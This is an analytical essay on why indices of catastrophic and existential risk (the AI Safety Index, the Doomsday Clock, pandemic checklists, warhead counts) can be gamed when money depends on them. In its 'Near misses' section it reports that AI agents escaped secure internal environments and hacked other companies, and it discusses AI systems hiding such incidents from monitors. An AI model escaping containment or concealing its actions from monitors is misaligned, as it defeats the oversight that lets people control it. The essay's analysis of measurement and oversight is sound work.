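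Companies now disclose more about their safety practices, but this doesn't show that the practices themselves have changed. Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had answered the survey for the first time. Five answered again in 2026, although xAI dropped out. Five companies have also published and updated safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks. American and European legal deadlines were approaching, so the law may explain the increase in disclosure better than the index does.

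There is less evidence of better conduct. Reviewers credited Meta with running more safety evaluations than before and OpenAI with broad testing by outsiders, but OpenAI's staff had been using the model widely for some time before that testing was complete. No company ran trials of how much its current flagship model would help people do harm, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations.

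Companies' conduct got worse on what is arguably the most important commitment. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all promised in some form to pause development if their systems came close to certain danger levels. All four have weakened or dropped those promises, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the industry's voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement. Two years of public grades did not prevent the retreat, though companies might have retreated further without the index.

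The grades also leave out how powerful a company's systems are, which affects the risk. Reviewers grade a company's practices against a fixed standard, so a company whose precautions improve slowly while its models improve quickly can earn a better grade and still pose a greater risk. In the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic got a C and Meta failed, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes press coverage. Two years later they had a C+ and a D+. The institute concludes that capabilities are advancing faster than the means of governing them, which suggests that the risk is growing even as grades improve.

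### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* created in 1947, uses no indicators. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board sets the hands each year after consulting a group of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. In January 2026 the board moved the hands from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest they have ever been. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) gives the reasons in prose, including military operations in three regions that carried a risk of nuclear escalation.

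Judgement has advantages here. The board could add climate change and AI to its concerns without redesigning a formula. Governments have no list of proxies to game, and no money depends on the result. Readers can also examine the argument and disagree with it.

A second on the Doomsday Clock doesn't correspond to any amount of risk, so nobody could work out from the Clock how much a programme was worth. At the end of the Cold War the hands stood at 17 minutes to midnight (Associated Press, *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight over threats from nuclear weapons*, 2026). That is 12 times as far from midnight as they are now, but it doesn't mean the danger is now 12 times as great. Forecasters who put the risk at 3% or 0.38% may be badly wrong, but their figures are probabilities that a funder could subtract or compare.

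It isn't clear what the Doomsday Clock's hands measure. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) describes them as both showing how much time humanity has left to avert a catastrophe and moving according to whether people took steps against the threats. The two can diverge, since governments may take many steps in a year when the danger grows even faster.

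The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, probably the closest the world has come to nuclear war, is the nearest thing to a test of the Doomsday Clock. The Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight both before and after the crisis. It next moved in 1963, back to twelve minutes, when the superpowers agreed to limit nuclear testing. One can argue that the Clock tracks long-term trends rather than passing emergencies, but it would then leave out the kind of event in which a catastrophe would most likely have begun.

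No one is paid to move the hands of the Doomsday Clock, but the people who set them have an interest in the result, because a record setting makes more headlines than a small move away from midnight. This possible bias would be hard to detect because there is no outcome to compare with the setting. The Clock works as a warning and a summary of expert concern, but its validity as a measure of risk is nearly untestable.

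### Evidence without a catastrophe

Covid-19 showed that smaller disasters can partly test an index of catastrophic risk. A designer can record the index's predictions in advance, wait for an ordinary epidemic or cyberattack, and see whether places with better scores did better. It would help to decide beforehand how to count losses and when to compare them, since both choices changed the result for the Global Health Security Index.

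A measure that works for small disasters may not work for large ones. *Comparison of the Bulut Index-Beta method and Global Health Security Index* describes a study that checked the 2019 index against other infectious diseases. The study found the index valid overall but inadequate for identifying threats that people create, which matter most for existential risk. A country with good hospitals and honest statistics may handle influenza well but have no way to stop someone from building a new pathogen.

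Near misses are closer to the real danger. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026, AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. These two companies have the highest grades in the AI Safety Index. But both have unusually capable models, and companies that monitor their systems and disclose problems will report more incidents than those that do neither. The same problem arose with Covid deaths. The incidents therefore don't show that the grades are upside down.

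Researchers could correct for it in a similar way if they knew what share of incidents each company catches, which exercises can help to estimate. Suppose outside testers secretly stage 20 escapes at a company and its monitors catch 15, or 75%. If the monitors also caught 30 real incidents that year, the true number was probably about 40. The estimate will be too low if real incidents are harder to spot than staged ones, which seems likely when an AI system is trying to hide them. Compulsory reporting would make such comparisons easier. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that an American task force commissioned work on an incident-reporting system for AI in October 2026.

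Exercises can also test an index directly. An unannounced drill would show whether laboratories with better scores contain a simulated leak faster. The drill would have to be a surprise so that laboratories couldn't prepare for it, as when Chicago retested classes suspected of cheating.

Even good results on near misses would leave a gap. Suppose an index has a correlation of a with near misses, and near misses have a correlation of b with the true risk of catastrophe. The correlation between the index and the risk then lies somewhere in the range

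ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose the index's correlation with near misses and near misses' correlation with the risk are both 0.6, which would be high for this kind of work. The correlation between the index and the risk could then be anywhere from −0.28 to 1, so the index could track the risk perfectly or be slightly negatively correlated with it. If the index is related to the risk only through near misses, the correlation is 0.36. When the first two correlations are equal, both must exceed about 0.71 to guarantee that the index is positively correlated with the risk.

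Researchers can estimate *a* by collecting enough incidents, but estimating *b* from data would take a record of catastrophes, which they don't have. They have to base *b* on an argument about how a near miss turns into a disaster, and people who disagree about that argument will disagree about the index, however many incidents they collect.

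## What an index of existential-risk reduction would reward

A funder who knows that every measure of catastrophic risk is doubtful might still combine several of them, in the hope that their faults differ. Suppose a foundation builds an index from five components and pays governments, AI companies and researchers to raise it. The components are scores on pandemic-preparedness checklists, the number of AI safety papers, AI systems' scores on safety tests, the number of deployed nuclear warheads, and a panel of experts' median estimate of existential risk. The foundation converts each to a scale from 0 to 100, on which a higher score should mean less danger, and averages them:

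I = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅) / 5

The index is imaginary, but funders and researchers already use versions of most of its parts.

### Pandemic checklists

A country with trained staff, good laboratories and a rehearsed plan should notice an outbreak sooner and have a better chance of containing it. The Pandemic Fund (2025), which the World Bank's board set up in 2022 to help poorer countries prepare, already uses checklist scores from 1 to 5 to monitor its grants. It prefers scores from the Joint External Evaluation, which outside experts carry out, but accepts a government's annual self-assessment if there is no external one.

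For a ministry that wants a better score, writing a document is easier than training laboratory staff. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, objects that the external evaluation gives credit for having a standard procedure without measuring how well it works. Giving itself a generous score is even easier for a government. Kentikelenis and Seabrooke (2022) point out in *Governing and Measuring Health Security* that the World Health Organization (WHO) has no legal mandate to verify self-assessments.

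Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity*, compared governments' scores for themselves with outside experts' scores in 93 countries that completed both in the same year. On a 100-point scale, the governments' scores were 13 points higher on average. The gap fell from 20 points in 2016–17 to 6 in 2022–23, as the WHO, where all the researchers work, revised both checklists and made them more alike. But every country in the comparison had volunteered for an outside evaluation, and governments that avoid one may exaggerate more.

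Even an honest score does not measure whether people would follow the plan in an emergency, or whether the plan would work against a pathogen designed to defeat it.

### Papers and test scores

AI safety research can reduce existential risk by showing developers how to find and correct dangerous behaviour. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, NunoSempere (2026) recommends estimating intermediate outputs, such as research papers, adjusted for quality. If an index counted papers without that adjustment, researchers could raise their scores by splitting one paper into two or having an AI system write papers that nobody needs.

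The count also leaves out whether the research speeds up the technology it is supposed to make safe. NunoSempere raises the possibility that the AI safety community has done more harm than good. People from an overlapping community helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success then attracted less scrupulous imitators. A count of safety papers would have gone up even if the community had done more harm than good.

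The case for safety tests is that a model that behaves well in a test will probably behave well in use. A developer can easily raise the score by training on the test or, if the test mostly measures general ability, by building a more capable model. The score doesn't measure how the model behaves in situations nobody tested, or how much damage it could do if it misbehaved.

### Deployed warheads

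Fewer deployed warheads should mean fewer accidents, and a smaller war if one breaks out, but whether an index improves depends on which warheads it counts. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that there were 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft. The total had fallen over the previous year because Russia and the United States were dismantling retired weapons, while the number deployed had risen by about 100. An index of all warheads would therefore have improved while an index of deployed warheads got worse. Much of the rise came from a new assessment of Russia's forces, so payments tied to the deployed count would have changed partly because analysts had revised their estimates.

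Counting rules add to the difficulty. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. According to the Congressional Research Service, it counted the actual warheads on missiles but only one for each bomber. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) called this a "fake" rule because a bomber could carry between 6 and 20. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted that the rule could also overstate the number, depending on what "deployed" means. If 60 bombers can carry ten warheads each but all the warheads are in storage, the count is 600 by capacity, 60 under the treaty and zero by what is on board.

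An air force could raise the index by moving weapons from a bomber base to a depot. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the United States could load the weapons stored at its bomber bases within days or weeks.

The count leaves out how quickly a war could start. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert. Taking some of them off alert would give leaders more time to recognise a false alarm, but the index wouldn't change because the missiles would still carry their warheads. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published a tentative list of nearly 30 intermediate goals for reducing nuclear risk, with rough ratings of each goal's effect and difficulty. The list includes hotlines between all nuclear powers, better early-warning systems and an end to any one leader's sole authority to launch. None of these would raise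 the index directly.

Rethink Priorities also warns that sensible-sounding goals can backfire in this field. For example, limiting the damage from a nuclear war might weaken deterrence and make war more likely. One entry on the list is "Increasing or decreasing the accuracy of nuclear weapons", so anyone adding accuracy to the index would first have to decide whether to reward increases or decreases.

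### The experts' median

Experts can take account of everything the other four components omit, but whoever appoints the panel can improve the score by changing its members. Suppose five experts put the risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. If the two most worried experts leave, the median falls from 5% to 2%, although nobody has changed their mind and the world is no safer.

The median also leaves out how worried the most worried expert is. If that person found alarming evidence and went from 20% to 60%, the median would still be 5%. The experts may lower their estimates when they see more safety papers and better test scores, in which case the index counts the same cosmetic improvement twice.

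Some terrible futures don't involve extinction. Researchers who study s-risks, the risks of suffering on a vast scale, have suggested their own proxies, including public concern for suffering, willingness to compromise, AI systems that fail safely, and safeguards against sadistic or psychopathic leaders. Adding these to an index would fill a gap, but averaging them would be a poor way to combine them. These researchers expect the worst outcomes when several dangers coincide, so they would rather keep every danger fairly low than eliminate one and ignore the rest, yet two safeguards that score 50 each have the same average as one that scores 100 and one that scores zero.

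### A good year on paper

The table shows how far the index could rise in a year without anyone reducing the risk. The 13 points are the average gap that Bishowkarma and colleagues found, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Component | Cosmetic change | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness | Governments score themselves instead of inviting outside experts | 13 |
| AI safety research | Researchers split their papers | 20 |
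| AI safety tests | Developers train on the tests | 20 |
| Deployed warheads | Air forces move a tenth of all deployed warheads to depots | 10 |
| Experts' median | The most worried experts leave the panel | 12 |
| Whole index | | 15 |

Nobody has to cheat on every component. Splitting papers and training on tests would by themselves raise the index by 8 points.

### How large a fine would stop it?

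Suppose a point earned through real work costs a grantee 10, a cosmetic point costs 2, and the foundation pays 12 for either. Real work then earns the grantee a profit of 2 per point, and cosmetic work earns 10.

If the foundation audited a fifth of all claims and refused to pay for false ones, a cosmetic point would still earn 0.8 × 12 − 2 = 7.6 on average. Adding a fine of 28 for anyone caught would bring that down to 2, and a larger fine would make real work pay better than cosmetic work. Without a fine, the foundation would have to audit two thirds of claims to bring the average down to 2.

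| | Real point | Cosmetic point |
|---|---|---|
| Profit with no audits | 2 | 10 |
| Average profit if a fifth of claims are audited | 2 | 7.6 |
| Average profit with the same audits and a fine of 28 | 2 | 2 |

This assumes that auditors always recognise cosmetic work when they see it. If q is the chance that the foundation both audits a cosmetic claim and recognises it, the fine has to be at least

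8/q − 12

If auditors recognise half of the cosmetic claims they examine, q is 0.1 and the fine rises to 68. If they recognise one in ten, the fine rises to 388. That is more than a small charity could pay, and a government would probably refuse to pay it.

Auditors can also wrongly reject honest work. Suppose they recognise half of the cosmetic claims they examine but also reject a tenth of the real ones. The fine then has to be 88 to make real and cosmetic work equally profitable, but both would earn nothing on average, so an honest grantee would have no financial reason to take part. If auditors are as likely to reject real work as cosmetic work, no fine is large enough to make the two equally profitable.

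### What could an auditor check?

| Component | What an auditor could check | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness | Whether a plan exists and staff can carry it out in a surprise drill | How the country would cope with an engineered pathogen |
| AI safety research | Whether another team gets the same results | Whether the work made a catastrophe less likely |
| AI safety tests | How the model does on new questions | How it behaves outside tests |
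| Deployed warheads | How many silos, submarines and bombers satellites can see | How many warheads each missile carries |
| Experts' median | Who was on the panel and what they answered | Whether they were right |

The warhead count used to be among the easier measures to check, because New START required inspections and data exchanges. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* reports that Russian officials promised to keep to the limits as long as the United States did. The Federation of American Scientists thinks on-site inspections are implausible in the near future, and one of its researchers has proposed that countries help each other count launchers by satellite instead.

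Much cosmetic work would pass any audit because it involves no false claim. An organization that writes a plan nobody uses, or splits one paper into two, can truthfully report the plan and both papers. To fine it for either, the auditor would have to decide whether the work reduced existential risk, and the foundation adopted the index because nobody can measure that.

### Carbon-market problems in a new setting

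Even the components that look easy to count would have the same trouble with baselines as carbon markets. After New START expired, the Federation of American Scientists calculated that the American and Russian arsenals could nearly double if both sides loaded as many warheads as possible, though it thought this highly unlikely. Suppose a country stays at 1,550 deployed warheads. The index would credit it with preventing 1,450 deployments if the baseline were 3,000, but none if the baseline were 1,550. A government paid for each prevented deployment would favour the larger baseline.

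The index would reward some work that would have happened anyway. If the foundation rewarded cuts in the total number of warheads, it would pay Russia and the United States to dismantle retired weapons they were already dismantling. The Pandemic Fund acknowledges that it can't attribute countries' progress solely to its own projects, because the countries also receive money from elsewhere. One contributor to *Why isn’t there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, an online discussion among people in effective altruism, guesses that at least the top fifth of charities working on the long-term future would find funding anyway. Rewarding those charities for their scores might add little to what they do.

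A project can also move risk to another place, technology or time. If one country tightens its laboratory rules, scientists may take dangerous experiments to a country with looser ones. Rethink Priorities suggests that complete nuclear disarmament might lead governments to develop other dangerous technologies for the same purpose. If a treaty delays a dangerous technology from the 2030s to the 2040s and nobody uses the extra decade to prepare, an index that pays out in 2040 rewards the delay as if it had reduced the total risk.

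Warheads removed from missiles can be put back, just as forests can burn down after earning carbon credits. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. A carbon registry can cancel spare credits to make up for a fire, but a foundation has no similar reserve of risk reduction. It could instead pay in instalments, for example 1.2 a year for ten years rather than 12 at once, and stop if the warheads are put back, provided someone can detect the change.

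The index's weights let a 10-point gain on AI tests cancel a 10-point loss on warheads, but they have no basis comparable to the one carbon markets use, which compare gases by how much they warm the planet. NunoSempere's objection to scoring projects with a checklist also applies, since a project that scores twice as high isn't necessarily twice as valuable. Even perfectly measured risks don't simply add up. If humanity has a 50% chance of surviving all other dangers, eliminating a separate 1% risk improves its overall chance of survival by only about half a percentage point, because half the time something else would have destroyed it anyway.

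Finally, paying people to remove dangers gives them a reason to create some, as it did at the factories that made waste gas in order to destroy it. If deploying a stored warhead costs 2 and removing it earns 12, a government can profit by doing both. Arms-control negotiators already know this incentive. According to the Arms Control Association's *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, some analysts regard Safeguard, an American missile-defence system, as a bargaining chip for the 1972 treaty that limited such defences, while others think it showed the Soviet Union that the United States was serious. *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip?* (Cooper, 2025) argues for acquiring new leverage to use with Russia and China. *Trump, Xi And Putin Hold 11,082 Nuclear Warheads* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the leaders of all three countries discussed nuclear cuts in November 2026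 but announced no agreement.

Building a weapon as a bargaining chip may be worthwhile if it leads to a treaty that both sides keep. A standing offer to pay for each warhead removed has no such end point, so it could keep rewarding states for building warheads to remove. The foundation could refuse to pay for removing any danger created after it announced the scheme, but this would work better for missiles in silos than for pathogens in freezers.

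### A unit that nobody can measure

The comparison with carbon fails in one important respect, because no one can measure a unit of existential risk. People can measure a tonne of carbon dioxide leaving a chimney, though they cannot measure the emissions avoided when a forest is not cut down.

One proposed unit is the microdoom, a one-in-a-million reduction in total existential risk. In the discussion about charity evaluators, one contributor supposes that a campaign for AI regulation has a 4% chance of success and that success would cut the risk by one percentage point, which makes the campaign worth 400 microdooms. The contributor adds that the regulation might instead increase the risk by five points, which would make the campaign worth −2,000. The contributor calls such estimates terrible but better than nothing. That seems fair for someone deciding where to give, since the estimates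 make the assumptions visible, but they are a poor basis for payment.

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* includes the further objection that people disagree about how long the dangerous period will last. Suppose a policy halves an annual risk of 1% for as long as the danger continues. Over ten years, it lowers the total risk by 4.7 percentage points, from 9.6% to 4.9%. Over a hundred years, it lowers the total risk by 24 points, from 63% to 39%. Two people who agree about what the policy does each year could therefore value it at 47,000 and 240,000 microdooms.

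Cost estimates are no more settled. NunoSempere calculates that reducing existential risk by 0.01 percentage points through AI safety research costs between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion. The top of that range is about 700 times the bottom, and the range covers only cases in which the research helps.

### What the four views would do with it

People who think any fixed set of proxies eventually fails would refuse to tie payments to this index, because it omits trust between governments, warning time and much else that grantees could sacrifice for points. Their case is weaker for a university department with a small grant, because a crude proxy can still help if the agent pursuing it is weak enough, which Marklund and colleagues call "Goldilocks' Law". Without an index, funders would need another way to choose grantees. One contributor to the discussion about charity evaluators argues that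 they can't do better than judge people's track records and the quality of their reasoning. Another doubts that good reasoning is a reliable sign of good results.

Those who favour better rules would redesign the index, for example by accepting only outside evaluations and surprise drills, testing AI models on new questions, counting warheads on high alert separately, and not letting gains on one component offset losses on another. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) recommends rotating the indicators, putting them under independent control and having auditors look for ways to cheat. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a proxy needs testing under the pressure it will face in use.

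The foundation could also switch to reimbursing costs and adding a fee of 2 per point. A real point and a cosmetic point would then both earn a profit of 2, even without a fine. Grantees would have a reason to inflate their bills, but an accountant could check them.

The Center for Global Development would simplify the preparedness component. It criticises the first version of the Pandemic Fund's framework for having 16 indicators and suggests the Fund might pay for progress on a single one. It also recommends rewarding countries for registering more births and deaths. Registration is easier to verify than readiness for an unknown disease, and a country that records deaths promptly can detect an epidemic sooner. But a single indicator would leave even more of a country's preparedness unmeasured than the 16 do.

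Supporters of later judgement would drop the formula and wait perhaps ten years. Evaluators could then check whether AI developers had used a piece of research and whether officials had followed an epidemic plan when they needed it. That would deal with most split papers and unread plans. It would help much less in judging warhead cuts, because a decade without nuclear war is likely whether or not a cut helped. Rethink Priorities puts the chance of nuclear conflict at about 1% a year, with a plausible range from 0.3% to 3%. At 1%, the world has a 90% chance of avoiding one for ten years. Evaluators would also need some way to penalise reckless projects that happened to succeed.

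Those who prefer forecasts would keep only the fifth component, but ask the experts how much each programme changes the risk. One suggestion in the discussion about charity evaluators is to open cheap public prediction markets on many projects, then pick a few at random for experts to study at length. If the experts study 20 of 1,000 projects and traders don't know which, the traders have some reason to take all 1,000 seriously. However, this checks the forecasts only against the experts' opinions.

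### Informing and paying

An index does less damage if no money depends on it. Without the payment in the earlier example, a cosmetic point loses 2 and a real point loses 10. Nobody then has a financial reason to fake a point or to earn one, so the foundation would need to fund the real work in some other way.

The Center for Global Development considers the Joint External Evaluation useful for planning but unsuitable as a basis for judging grants or allocating money. A high score doesn't guarantee good performance, just as passing a driving test doesn't guarantee that someone will drive well. A health ministry that wants to find its weak points has good reason to answer honestly, but it has a reason to hide them if its budget depends on a high score.

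A health ministry may also have a reason to exaggerate its country's weaknesses. Kentikelenis and Seabrooke observe that governments use poor scores to attract attention and good ones to deflect blame. The team behind the Global Health Security Index has recommended that funders use it to find the countries most in need of help. If low scores bring in aid, a ministry gains by looking unprepared. Whether a ministry inflates or deflates its score therefore depends on how the funder uses it, and the funder can't correct for this without knowing which incentive is stronger.

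Publishing an index only for information also carries risks. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, President Trump cited America's first place in the Global Health Security Index as evidence that there was no need for alarm. Kentikelenis and Seabrooke also report growing pressure on development organisations to use preparedness indicators in their funding decisions, so a measure designed to inform can later become a basis for funding. The external evaluations are partly protected against this because their scores appear in the text of each country's report instead of in a ready-made ranking table.

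Good information is also hard to produce. A writer called Larks published a yearly comparison of AI safety organisations for many years, then stopped because it took a huge amount of work and it was never clear how many people it helped. Some donors did say it had influenced them, sometimes years later.

A foundation could publish the five components separately and use them to decide what to investigate. If the total number of warheads fell while the number deployed rose, it could ask why, with no payment or fine depending on the figures. It could also help grantees measure things closer to their own work. One contributor to the discussion about charity evaluators works on detecting pandemics early by sequencing genetic material, and wants to know how many people must catch a virus before it shows up in the data. The team can use the answer to improve its methods, even if nobody can convert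 it into microdooms.
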